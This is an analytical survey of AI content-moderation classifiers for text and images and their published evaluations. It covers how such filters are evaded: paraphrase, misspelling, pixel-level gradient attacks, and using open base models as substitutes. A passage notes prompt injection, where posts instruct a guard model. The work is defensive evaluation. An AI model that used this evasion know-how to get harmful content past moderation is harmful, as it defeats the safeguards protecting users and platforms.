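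OpenAI's strongest claims for the new model concern language. It tested 40 languages and reported that the new model improved on the old one by 42% overall and did better in 98% of the languages. Telugu had the largest gain, at 6.4 times, followed by Bengali at 5.6 times. OpenAI plotted the results as AUPRC, which can't exceed 1. If the multiples refer to that measure, the old model scored at most about 0.16 in Telugu, and a moderator can't tell from a gain on so low a score how much harmful Telugu text the new model still misses. OpenAI also said that the new model did better in each of ten languages, including Spanish, Chinese and English, than the old one did in English.

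OpenAI also calibrated the scores to match the chance that an item breaks its policies, so about 30% of texts that score 0.3 should be violations. That can hold only for content similar to the calibration data. If people learn to edit harmful posts until they score 0.3, far more than 30% of the posts with that score may be harmful.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives figures for each category. It describes training data drawn from a continuous loop of de-identified real-world text, active learning, expert labelling and targeted synthetic examples, which is essentially the 2022 approach. OpenAI names the same public test set for both models, which allows a rough comparison of their AUPRC on text.

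| Category | 2022 model | Omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hateful threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |

The larger model scored much higher on violence and harassment, slightly higher on self-harm, and no higher on hate and ordinary sexual content. OpenAI's policies may have changed between the two tests, so small differences mean little. A newer subcategory, for text that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it, scored 0.673, among the lowest, though its rarity may explain part of that. The document has no results for images or deliberately altered text.

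### Guard models

Companies with chatbots needed a slightly different filter from those used for social media posts, because a user asking for harmful advice and a chatbot giving it present different problems. Existing services did not distinguish between the two. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, gave this as one reason for building a new classifier at Meta. They also objected that existing services enforced fixed policies, could be used only through the provider's interface and relied on small models.

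Llama Guard is a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2. It receives a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories that apply. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as the score, so a service can set a threshold as with an ordinary classifier.

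During training, the researchers removed categories from the list at random to make the model use it. If they removed every category that a conversation violated, they changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that had only memorised which conversations were unsafe would get these examples wrong.

Llama Guard's training and test data together contained 13,997 examples. The prompts came from an existing Anthropic dataset, a Llama model wrote the replies, and Meta's internal red team labelled both. Only 89 of the prompts concerned self-harm, compared with 1,750 on violence and hate and 3,915 on criminal planning. The researchers kept a quarter of the data for testing, so the test set had about 22 self-harm prompts. Llama Guard's AUPRC for self-harm prompts, 0.842, is therefore much less certain than its 0.857 for violence and hate.

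OpenAI's service scored 0.417 on the same self-harm prompts. On the replies, it scored 0.666 and Llama Guard scored 0.943. Some of the gap may come from the policy. Under Meta's rules, if a user expresses an intention to self-harm, even an entirely supportive reply counts as unsafe unless it links to suitable health resources. A classifier with a different definition of harmful content would fail many of these cases because of that difference alone. On OpenAI's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service scored 0.856. Adding two to four examples per category to the instructions raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872.

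Other developers soon adapted language models too. Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, and *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also describes a method for generating training data. The Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard on a Mistral model. Meta's Llama Guard 4 accepts images, and GuardReasoner generates reasoning steps before its classification. By late 2025, Chakrabarti and colleagues could compare 11 such systems, though some, like omni-moderation, were for moderating user content in general, not just chatbots.

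These models have been trained on a great deal of text, but they can still miss specialist meanings. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request may be about misleading investors. As in algospeak, a word with ordinary spelling has a second meaning, but people who use the term aren't necessarily trying to evade moderation.

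Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. The model they trained on this material beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies in a test labelled by domain experts. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, which gave their model an advantage. The result suggests that training can fill a known gap in vocabulary, but it doesn't show how well the model handles terms missing from the training data.

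### Generated training images

Examples are even harder to obtain for images, because collecting and labelling real ones exposes people to disturbing material. In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's ShieldGemma team used an image generator to make many of its examples. Their classifier is a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with three default policies: sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content, which includes terrorism and instructions for suicide.

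The team first wrote down each policy and its exceptions. A language model then produced branching lists of topics, settings, regions and visual styles. The system combined one entry from each list to write a description of an image, perhaps an attack in a market in the style of a pointillist painting. Google's Imagen turned the descriptions into about 10,000 images per policy. The team added 120,000 real images from the web whose captions a text classifier had given at least a slight chance of breaking a policy. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the training data.

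A further set covered borderline cases. The team generated image descriptions that the first, text-only ShieldGemma wrongly flagged or wrongly passed, judged against a much larger model based on Gemini. Training on images of these scenes raised F1 by 2.4 points for danger and 2.7 for violence, but did not change it for sexual content.

The finished classifier answers "Yes" or "No" to whether an image breaks a given policy. At the simplest setting, its score is:

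score = (P(Yes) + α) / (P(Yes) + P(No) + 2α)

P is the probability of each answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75 when α is 0 and 0.70 when α is 0.1. Raising α moves scores towards 0.5 to allow for uncertainty.

On the team's own test set, F1 was 88.6 out of 100 for sexual content, 93.7 for danger and 85.0 for violence. On UnsafeBench images that the team had relabelled under its own policies, F1 for sexual content was only 64.2, though the other models in the comparison scored lower.

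The borderline images that the researchers call adversarial are new pictures of ambiguous scenes. Someone trying to evade a filter often starts with a clearly harmful image and then blurs it, recolours it or covers part of it. Training on ambiguous scenes may not help a classifier much against these edits. The researchers also excluded harmless pictures that become harmful because of the text printed on them.

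### Models that read a policy

Llama Guard could adapt to a new list of categories, but its developers had trained it on a single policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of text models that take any written policy along with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that develops shared safety tools, calls this "bring-your-own-policy".

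The main appeal of policy-reading models against evasion is that they can be updated quickly. When moderators discover a new code word, they can add a sentence to the policy and apply it the same day, whereas a conventional classifier would need new labels and further training. Someone still has to discover the word, so a policy-reading model may shorten how long a trick works but won't stop its first use.

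In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model correctly judged 46.3% of texts when tested on several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. These figures are low partly because a single mistake on any policy counts as a failure. A model that judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right for only 48% of texts.

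OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform reasoning models, and that reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI devoted up to 16% of computing power to safety reasoning in some recent launches. To save time and computing power, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal reasoning model should examine. An altered post may therefore only have to evade the smaller classifiers, because the reasoning model receives only what they pass on.

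CoPE, a much smaller model from the start-up Zentropi, avoids the extra computation of reasoning by answering with a single digit, 0 or 1. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on the same texts under contradictory policies. For example, one hate-speech policy might prohibit subtle slights against many groups, and another only violent threats against a few. A post could violate the first policy but be acceptable under the second, so the model had to read the policy to answer correctly.

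This works only if the policies are clear. To check a draft policy, the researchers had a language model reword it without changing its meaning, then used a GPT-4-based tool to label the same texts under both versions. They examined the texts that received different labels, rewrote the unclear passages in the policy, and repeated the process until the agreement between the two sets of labels exceeded an F1 of 0.9. The table shows CoPE's F1 scores beside those of two other models.

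| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, internal test | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Hate, public Ethos dataset | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Sexual content, internal test | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Self-harm, internal test | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| Harassment, internal test | 73% | 30% | 52% |

CoPE leads most clearly on tests its own developers built. On Ethos, which other researchers created, the three models are almost equal. All of these tests were in English.

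In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026), Dave Willner, one of CoPE's developers, argues for such models on practical grounds. He says enforcement has always lagged behind policy because every policy change meant weeks or months of relabelling. He co-founded Zentropi, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. As an example, he describes a classifier he made in about an hour to detect requests to undress or sexualise real people in photographs, after users of the chatbot Grok had created many such images. He reports that the classifier recognised euphemisms, hypothetical questions and several languages.

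Willner says he had not tested it on a second dataset and expected lower accuracy there. He also says the users were hardly trying to disguise their requests. His example therefore supports the claim about speed much better than any claim about resistance to evasion.

### Early reasons for doubt

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that their own model was "not strong at handling typos and adversarial inputs". To see which text the model relied on, they removed pieces of training examples for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or higher. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. In about 97% of cases, the remaining text was harmful. The weakness appeared in the other cases. When an insult had spaces between its letters, the model relied on only the last two letters. Spaces inside words had also worked against Perspective in 2017.

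A high score on ordinary content can hide such a weakness, just as Perspective's overall HateCheck score hid its trouble with negation. Public tests of altered spelling can also become less useful once developers train on them. OpenAI's 2022 training data included HateCheck sentences, some with numbers in place of letters, so a good HateCheck result for that model would have been weak evidence that it could resist evasion. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which language models used for moderation were overconfident and often unreliable on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. Overconfidence is a particular problem for a service that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators, because they don't review the model's confident mistakes.

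Foundation models follow written instructions, so they also brought a risk that older classifiers didn't have: a post might contain an instruction to the classifier, which is known as prompt injection. Inan and colleagues warned that Llama Guard might be vulnerable to this. OpenAI later tested whether a user's message could override a rule set by the system's operator. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 0.728 out of 1, and the smaller one 0.512. The general models they were based on scored 0.780 and 0.639, so training them to apply policies had not made them more resistant. However, OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, and the models may behave differently when they are only classifying posts.

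Many classifiers are built on the same few foundation models. Of the 11 systems that Chakrabarti and colleagues compared, four use Meta's Llama models and three use Mistral's. If a base model splits a disguised word into meaningless pieces, every classifier built on it starts with the same weakness. Attackers can also download many of these base models and use them as close substitutes for the classifier they want to evade.

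Developers can also pass on a model's blind spots by using it to label training data. Gemini labelled the training images for ShieldGemma 2, and a GPT-4 tool produced most of CoPE's labels. If the labelling model misses a harm and no person corrects the label, the new classifier learns to treat that content as acceptable.

Training can make classifiers built on the same base model treat ordinary text differently. CoPE and the first ShieldGemma both come from Gemma 2, but on CoPE's self-harm test, 83% of CoPE's flags were correct, compared with 69% of ShieldGemma's. To find out whether they still share blind spots, a tester would have to give both the same altered texts and count how often they fail on the same ones.

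## Image benchmarks and the first comparisons by harm category, 2020 to 2025

ShieldGemma 2's developers left out harmless pictures that become harmful because of the text printed on them. Facebook's AI researchers had published a test for this kind of content five years earlier, in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020). One example in the paper puts the friendly sentence "love the way you smell today" on a photograph of a skunk. The sentence and the photograph are harmless separately, but together they make an insult.

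A model could do well on such memes without combining picture and text, for instance by using words that are common in the hateful ones. To prevent this, the researchers added "benign confounders", which are copies of a hateful meme with either the picture or the text replaced to make it harmless. In the skunk example, they could swap the skunk for roses, or keep the skunk and change the text to say that skunks have a very particular smell. A model that reads only the text must give the same answer for the skunk and the roses when the text is the same, so it gets one of them wrong.

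The annotators started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States, which contained 162,000 distinct memes. They removed memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows. They also removed memes with nudity, suicidal content or calls to violence, so the collection measures almost only hate. They then rebuilt the memes with licensed stock photographs, and other annotators rated how hateful the results were. The process produced 10,000 memes and took an average of 27 minutes of annotators' time per meme.

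Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be 50% accurate. A model that used only the picture reached about 53%, and one that used only the text reached 63%. The best model using both reached 69.5%, while trained annotators reached 84.7%. The models received each meme's text as a separate transcript, so none of the 15-point gap between the best model and the annotators came from failing to read the words in the picture.

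Facebook then held a competition that drew 3,173 participants, according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-place entry. The organisers prepared 2,000 memes for the final test. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) explains that some were harmless memes chosen because VisualBERT, the type of model that had done best in the original study, misclassified them. Scores on the two test sets therefore aren't directly comparable.

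Researchers still use the collection. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) uses it to test a general-purpose OpenAI model, and describes a consensus that moderating memes requires models that combine picture and text. The 2026 audit by Alecci and colleagues also uses it, but doesn't update the comparison with people because OpenAI's moderation model has no hate score for images.

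### How UnsafeBench was made

Hateful Memes covers only one harm. To compare several, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *UnsafeBench*, a set of images in 11 categories taken from the content policy of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. They turned the policy's definitions into search terms and had a language model suggest more, for a total of 158. They used these terms to search LAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images.

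The searches returned 12,932 images. Two of the researchers labelled each one as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge, and a third decided when they disagreed. They excluded the 2,786 images they couldn't judge, which left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The safe images had also come up in searches for harmful content, so they are probably harder to classify than ordinary photographs.

The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

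kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The preprint gives a kappa of 0.47 (moderate agreement), while the conference version, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), gives 0.697 (substantial agreement) and reports that the annotators agreed on 78% of images. The numbers of safe, unsafe and unclear images are identical in the two versions, so the increase probably comes from a different calculation rather than better labels. If the annotators used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final data, they would have agreed on 37% of images by chance, and 78% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.65, much closer to the later figure. With either kappa, the annotators disagreed about a substantial share of the images.

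The choice of policy also affects the results. OpenAI wrote the policy to restrict what people could create with DALL·E, so it covers pictures of ballot boxes and medical treatment, which a social network would have little reason to remove. The categories also overlap, and the researchers' examples list eating disorders under both "Self-Harm" and "Shocking", even though each image could have only one category.

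### Eight classifiers and their scores

The researchers tested five conventional classifiers and three built on vision-language models, which respond in text to an image and a written question. Four of the conventional classifiers use CLIP, a foundation model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Q16 sorts images into morally positive and negative. MultiHeaded has separate outputs for five harms, and its developers trained it on only 800 AI-generated images. The filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion compares each image with 20 sensitive concepts, and NSFW_Detector mainly detects nudity and sexual content. The fifth conventional classifier is NudeNet, which its developers trained from scratch on about 160,000 images.

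The vision-language models were LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. Qu and colleagues asked each model about every image in three ways and took the majority answer. They counted a refusal as "unsafe".

The table gives the F1 scores of GPT-4V and of the best conventional classifier in each category. All of these models are now old, so the scores describe moderation around 2024. The last column, calculated from the number of images, gives the score of a program that flags every image.

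| Category | Unsafe images, out of all | Classifiers scored | Best conventional | GPT-4V | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 683 of 1,054 | 7 | 0.785 | 0.847 | 0.786 |
| Shocking | 594 of 1,151 | 5 | 0.784 | 0.839 | 0.681 |
| Political | 487 of 831 | 5 | 0.600 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| Illegal activity | 448 of 859 | 4 | 0.571 | 0.780 | 0.686 |
| Violence | 406 of 960 | 5 | 0.648 | 0.738 | 0.594 |
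| Harassment | 209 of 933 | 5 | 0.475 | 0.681 | 0.366 |
| Deception | 281 of 809 | 4 | 0.652 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| Self-harm | 185 of 994 | 4 | 0.483 | 0.590 | 0.314 |
| Spam | 316 of 796 | 3 | – | 0.537 | 0.568 |
| Health | 279 of 769 | 4 | 0.498 | 0.492 | 0.532 |
| Hate | 160 of 990 | 5 | 0.533 | 0.423 | 0.278 |

Seven of the eight classifiers could detect sexual content, but only four could detect self-harm, and of those four, only Q16 was a conventional classifier. NudeNet covered only sexual content and could not detect the other ten categories.

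Qu and colleagues conclude that the classifiers detect sexual and shocking images best and do worst on hate, harassment and self-harm. This ranking calls for caution because F1 rises with the share of harmful images in a test, and 65% of the images in the sexual category were harmful, compared with 16% in the hate category. None of the conventional classifiers scored higher on sexual images than a program that flags everything. They were still far more useful than such a program because they correctly passed harmless images, which F1 does not count.

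The researchers report that GPT-4V missed only 14.4% of the hateful images but wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones. With 830 harmless images and 160 hateful ones, that means about 353 false alarms and 137 correct flags, which gives the low F1 of 0.42. With the same error rates and the sexual category's mix of images, the F1 would be 0.82, almost as high as GPT-4V's actual score on sexual content. Its lower F1 on hate (0.423, compared with 0.847 on sexual content) is therefore poor evidence that hateful images get past GPT-4V more easily than sexual ones.

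Q16 had a higher F1 for hate, 0.533, but missed 30.6% of the hateful images, twice the share GPT-4V missed. A service worried about evasion might well prefer GPT-4V and accept that its moderators would have more false alarms to review. The F1 of 0.590 for self-harm is also ambiguous, because it can come from many misses or from many false alarms.

The researchers also found 58 images with hateful content that neither model flagged, including some with neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. These can't all come from the hate category, because GPT-4V missed only about 23 of the 160 images in that category, so some may have been in other categories.

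GPT-4V's performance also depended on the wording of the question. Its overall F1 was 0.61 when the researchers asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when they included the definition of the category. Classifying 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, which is too expensive and too slow for a large service.

### Real and AI-generated images

Several classifiers did worse on AI-generated images than on real ones. On sexual content, F1 fell from 0.833 to 0.727 for Stable Diffusion's filter, from 0.783 to 0.678 for NSFW_Detector, and from 0.650 to 0.596 for NudeNet. On violence, it fell from 0.693 to 0.612 for Q16 and from 0.774 to 0.712 for GPT-4V. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-generated images, scored higher on generated images of violence (0.533) than on real ones (0.247). LLaVA also did better on generated images overall.

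Some of the drop in scores from real to generated images again comes from the mix of images. The share of harmful images was higher among the real sexual images than among the generated ones. That difference alone would lower the F1 of a program that flags everything from 0.82 on the real images to 0.76 on the generated ones, and NudeNet's drop is no larger. The drops on violence are stronger evidence that classifiers do worse on generated images, because in that category the generated set had the higher share of harmful images, which should have raised the scores.

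To find out what caused the errors, the researchers grouped the misclassified images by similarity. The generated ones often showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, or were grids of several small pictures. The researchers tested both features by taking real images that NSFW_Detector, NudeNet or Q16 had classified correctly and making versions that looked more and more like oil paintings, or that repeated the picture in a grid. After they discarded versions in which the content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained.

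The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid larger. This is better evidence than the comparison between collections, because the subject of the picture stays the same. But there were only 17 originals, and because the classifiers had got all of them right, their accuracy could not rise. The researchers also assume that a painting of a violent scene is as unsafe as a photograph of it, which they acknowledge is an open question. Some of these mistakes would be correct decisions under a policy that makes an exception for art.

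### Changes too small to see

The robustness test measured how well the classifiers withstood slight changes to the pixels. Qu and colleagues set one limit for all the methods, small enough that people would hardly notice the difference. The attack on a conventional classifier looks for the following:

best attack = the change within the limit that makes the classifier's error as large as possible

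Random Gaussian noise served as a comparison. The other three methods use the model's gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, in the direction that increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the limit on how much it can change. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. For the vision-language models, the researchers aimed the changes at a particular wrong answer, because just pushing such a model away from "safe" might make it write something unrelated.

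The researchers drew 500 images that a classifier had judged correctly, repeated this three times and calculated robust accuracy. They left out GPT-4V because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its gradients. Each table cell gives the result for real images first, then for AI-generated ones.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 49.7% / 31.3% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 17.0% / 11.5% |
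| MultiHeaded | 70.7% / 47.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 32.1% / 15.7% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 60.3% / 35.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 4.7% / 6.9% |
| NSFW_Detector | 60.3% / 45.1% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 42.3% / 32.5% |
| NudeNet | 10.5% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 9.2% / 8.2% |
| LLaVA | 78.4% / 64.8% | 71.2% / 58.7% | 45.8% / 46.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 62.1% / 64.8% | 47.2% / 56.5% | 16.3% / 32.4% |

The vision-language models held up much better, especially against PGD, which defeated the conventional classifiers almost every time. Random noise hardly affected any of the seven, which all kept at least 94.5% of their correct decisions. The reported averages include the noise results, which makes the weaker models look more robust than they are. NudeNet's average on real images is about 30% with the noise results included and under 7% without them.

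The vision-language models were still vulnerable. An attacker can choose whichever method works best, and InstructBLIP kept only 16.3% of its correct decisions on real images under DeepFool. DeepFool also damaged both models more than PGD did, which suggests that PGD had not found the most harmful changes. A stronger attack might have lowered these figures further.

Qu and colleagues attribute the advantage to training on large amounts of general data. NudeNet, the classifier they found least robust, is also the only one trained from scratch. But the comparison can't show that the training data is the cause, because the models also differ in size, design and how they give their answers.

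Most of the classifiers were easier to fool with AI-generated images. The researchers compared confidence scores for four of the conventional classifiers. The scores tended to be lower for these images, so a smaller change could flip the decision. InstructBLIP, the exception, did slightly better on generated images under FGSM and much better under DeepFool.

The researchers split these results by the source of the image but not by harm category, so the results can't show whether self-harm images are easier to disguise than violent ones. Robust accuracy also covers safe and unsafe images together, so an attack that makes a classifier flag a harmless picture counts the same as one that gets a harmful picture past it. All three gradient methods are white-box attacks.

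### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues trained their own classifiers, called PerspectiveVision, on 80% of their images. The best version overall is an adapted LLaVA that receives a list of harm categories with each image. As in Llama Guard's training, the researchers varied the list and changed the correct answer to "safe" when the list left out the category that an image violated.

This version of PerspectiveVision reached an F1 of 0.844 on the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V, 0.515 for Google's SafeSearch and 0.475 for Microsoft's filter. The comparison favours PerspectiveVision because the same people collected and labelled its training images and the test images. The commercial filters also had no category for several of the 11 harms.

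Five outside datasets provide a fairer test. Across all six datasets, PerspectiveVision scored 0.836 and GPT-4V scored 0.830, so PerspectiveVision's advantage nearly disappears. It kept a clear lead on AI-generated images, scoring 0.790 to GPT-4V's 0.665.

Three of the outside datasets, on pornography, self-harm and violence, seem from their descriptions to contain only harmful images. A classifier can't raise a false alarm on such a set, so its precision is always 100%, and its F1 can be converted directly into recall:

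recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

By this calculation, SafeSearch flagged about 56% of the self-harm images and 18% of the violent ones, while Microsoft's filter flagged about 89% of each. The self-harm result is surprising because SafeSearch has no self-harm category. Its flags presumably came from other categories, such as violence. The violence set has only 132 images, and some show people holding knives or jumping over walls, so SafeSearch may have been right not to flag some of them.

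Training also seemed to make LLaVA much harder to fool. Its average robust accuracy, including random noise, was 67 to 73% before training. PerspectiveVision, the trained version, scored 95% on UnsafeBench and 91% on a separate set of generated images. The researchers describe no altered images in the training data, so the reason for such a large gain is unclear. The model may have become more confident in its decisions, so that small changes no longer flip them. Or its gradients may have become less useful for finding the changes that still fool it. An adaptive attack designed for PerspectiveVision could help distinguish between these explanations.

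### LlavaGuard and the choice of policy

At about the same time, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) adapted newer LLaVA models to moderation in *LlavaGuard*. Their policy has nine categories, including self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. They started with an existing database of images, but it had hardly any sexual content and only a few pictures of self-harm, so they added images from web searches until every category had at least 100.

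They also wanted the model to follow changes in policy, since cannabis, for instance, is legal in some countries and not in others. For some unsafe images, they created "policy exceptions" by rewriting the policy to allow the image's category and changing the correct answer to "safe". The table shows results on their own test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful images that a model flags and the share of harmless images that it passes.

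| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (7 billion parameters) | 90.8% | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| ImageGuard | 71.0% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 66.9% | 45.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.3% | 0.6% | 100% |

OpenAI's omni-moderation model missed more than half of the unaltered harmful images. It doesn't score images for hate and has no category for disasters, so it could not have caught all of them. Meta made Llama Guard 3 Vision for conversations with a chatbot, which helps explain why it marked nearly every image submitted without a conversation as safe.

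Helff and colleagues combine balanced accuracy and the share of policy exceptions that a model gets right into a single score:

policy exception score = 2 × exceptions correct × balanced accuracy / (exceptions correct + balanced accuracy)

LlavaGuard scored 89.9% and ImageGuard 27.0%, which means that ImageGuard got only about one exception in six right. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 66.9% without following the policy. The correct answer to every exception is "safe", so a model that always answers "safe" gets them all right, and the score is informative only alongside recall.

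The other models' results varied a lot between categories, and ImageGuard's recall was especially poor for hate, humiliation and harassment. Helff and colleagues tested borderline images separately and found LlavaGuard only slightly less accurate on them. As with ShieldGemma 2's borderline images, this tests how the model handles difficult content, not edited content.

### Disputed labels and later results

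Google's ShieldGemma team relabelled the 603 images in UnsafeBench's test set that cover sexual content, violence and self-harm. Far fewer of them counted as harmful under Google's policies than under the original labels. The violence and danger category had so few harmful images left that *ShieldGemma 2* reports the share of harmless images each model correctly passed instead of an F1 score. ShieldGemma 2 passed 95.9%, GPT-4o mini 62.5% and LlavaGuard 40.1%, or only 13% when LlavaGuard used its own policy. LlavaGuard had a balanced accuracy of 91% on its developers' test, but it flagged most of the images in this category that were harmless by Google's standards.

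Alecci and colleagues cite earlier research in warning that UnsafeBench may contain wrong labels and may not match the policies of moderation services. Labels can differ between policies without either being wrong. The ShieldGemma team judged self-harm images under its policy on dangerous content, which prohibits encouraging or facilitating harm. A picture that shows an injury without encouraging harm could therefore break DALL·E's old rules but be acceptable under Google's. The moderate kappa in the preprint suggests that some labels are also wrong, but the relabelling can't show how many.

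The 2026 audit allows a rough update on the same data. UnsafeBench has 1,274 images labelled unsafe in the three categories the audit used, and OpenAI's current model flagged 704 images in total. Even if every flag was correct, the model would have caught about 55% of the images that Qu and colleagues considered harmful.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), another recent comparison, reports more favourable results. It checked three classifiers on 400 AI-generated images against labels that two human annotators had agreed on after discussion. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the labels for 59.0% of the images, MultiHeaded for 73.5%, and a newer service that the study calls "Moderation API", presumably OpenAI's, for 89.2%.

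## Tests of text moderation under rewording and dialect, 2025 and 2026

Early text classifiers missed insults with a letter or two changed and hateful text with friendly words added, and they often treated the name of a minority group as a warning sign. Developers hoped that foundation models would make fewer of these mistakes. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that misspelling now does little to help harmful text in standard English get past most of these models. Paraphrase, insinuation and added friendly words still get a lot of harmful text through.

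### Misspelled and reworded English

In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) ran three older attack programs against 13 systems, including commercial services, guard models and general-purpose language models. The programs mostly misspell words or replace letters with lookalikes. Depending on the system, between 5% and 63% of short harmful messages passed as safe. The figure was about 19% for OpenAI's omni-moderation, 8 to 13% for three general-purpose models from OpenAI and Amazon, and 62 to 63% for the smallest ShieldGemma model.

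These rates overstate the effect of misspelling because they include messages the systems would have missed anyway. The same study's results for unaltered messages suggest that omni-moderation already missed about 12% and GPT-4o about 6%, so the edits added only a few percentage points. Each system also missed almost the same share regardless of which program made the edits. The systems may cope well with misspellings, or the programs may have made weak edits.

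Paraphrasing did more damage. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial services: OpenAI's, Google's, Clarifai's and Perspective. The OpenAI model was text-moderation-007, which is older than omni-moderation. The researchers took comments about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation from a public dataset by Jigsaw and added 1,147 political comments from Reddit. They then either translated one sentence of a comment into German and back, or had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the whole comment. Neither method was an attempt to fool a classifier. They measured the effect as follows:

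robustness error = |share of comments flagged before − share flagged after|

Translation had little effect, with errors between 1 and 6 percentage points. Paraphrasing changed the share by 20 to 32 points for OpenAI's model, 9 to 17 for Google's, 7 to 14 for Perspective and 5 to 13 for Clarifai's.

Clarifai's service looks the most robust by this measure, but it flags few comments and so has few flags to lose. On the Reddit comments, OpenAI's model kept only 35% of its flags after paraphrasing, an attack success rate (ASR) of 65%. Perspective and Clarifai's service also lost more than half of theirs.

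Some of those comments were no longer harmful, because GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to soften what it rewrote. In one case, it turned an insult about a "nasty woman" into praise for a "fierce" one. Achara and Chhabra checked the rewrites by hand and found that 16 of 100 harmful Reddit comments had become harmless, as had 19 of 200 comments from the Jigsaw data. If the Reddit share also holds for the comments that OpenAI's model had flagged, 84 of every 100 were still harmful after paraphrasing, and at least 49 of those 84, or 58%, would have passed.

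### Hate without slurs, and harmless mentions of a group

Implicit hate speech expresses hatred through stereotypes, irony or insinuation, without any word that a filter would recognise. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared how five commercial services handle implicit hate speech and open abuse. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, before OpenAI released omni-moderation. The Microsoft product they tested was Azure Content Moderator, not Azure AI Content Safety. Each cell gives the share of hateful texts that the service missed, then the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged.

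| Test set | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (explicit, longer texts) | 8% / 8% | 2% / 58% | 28% / 20% | 26% / 17% | 21% / 3% |
| HateXplain (explicit, short texts) | 20% / 44% | 4% / 77% | 10% / 61% | 9% / 41% | 21% / 42% |
| SBIC (implicit, written by people) | 25% / 13% | 22% / 50% | 42% / 32% | 53% / 9% | 55% / 22% |
| ToxiGen (implicit, partly machine-written) | 52% / 7% | 36% / 39% | 64% / 16% | 54% / 6% | 75% / 1% |

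The table gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as about 54%, not the 33.2% that Hartmann and colleagues report. Half of that test set is hateful, and the 70.3% accuracy they report for OpenAI is possible only with the higher miss rate.

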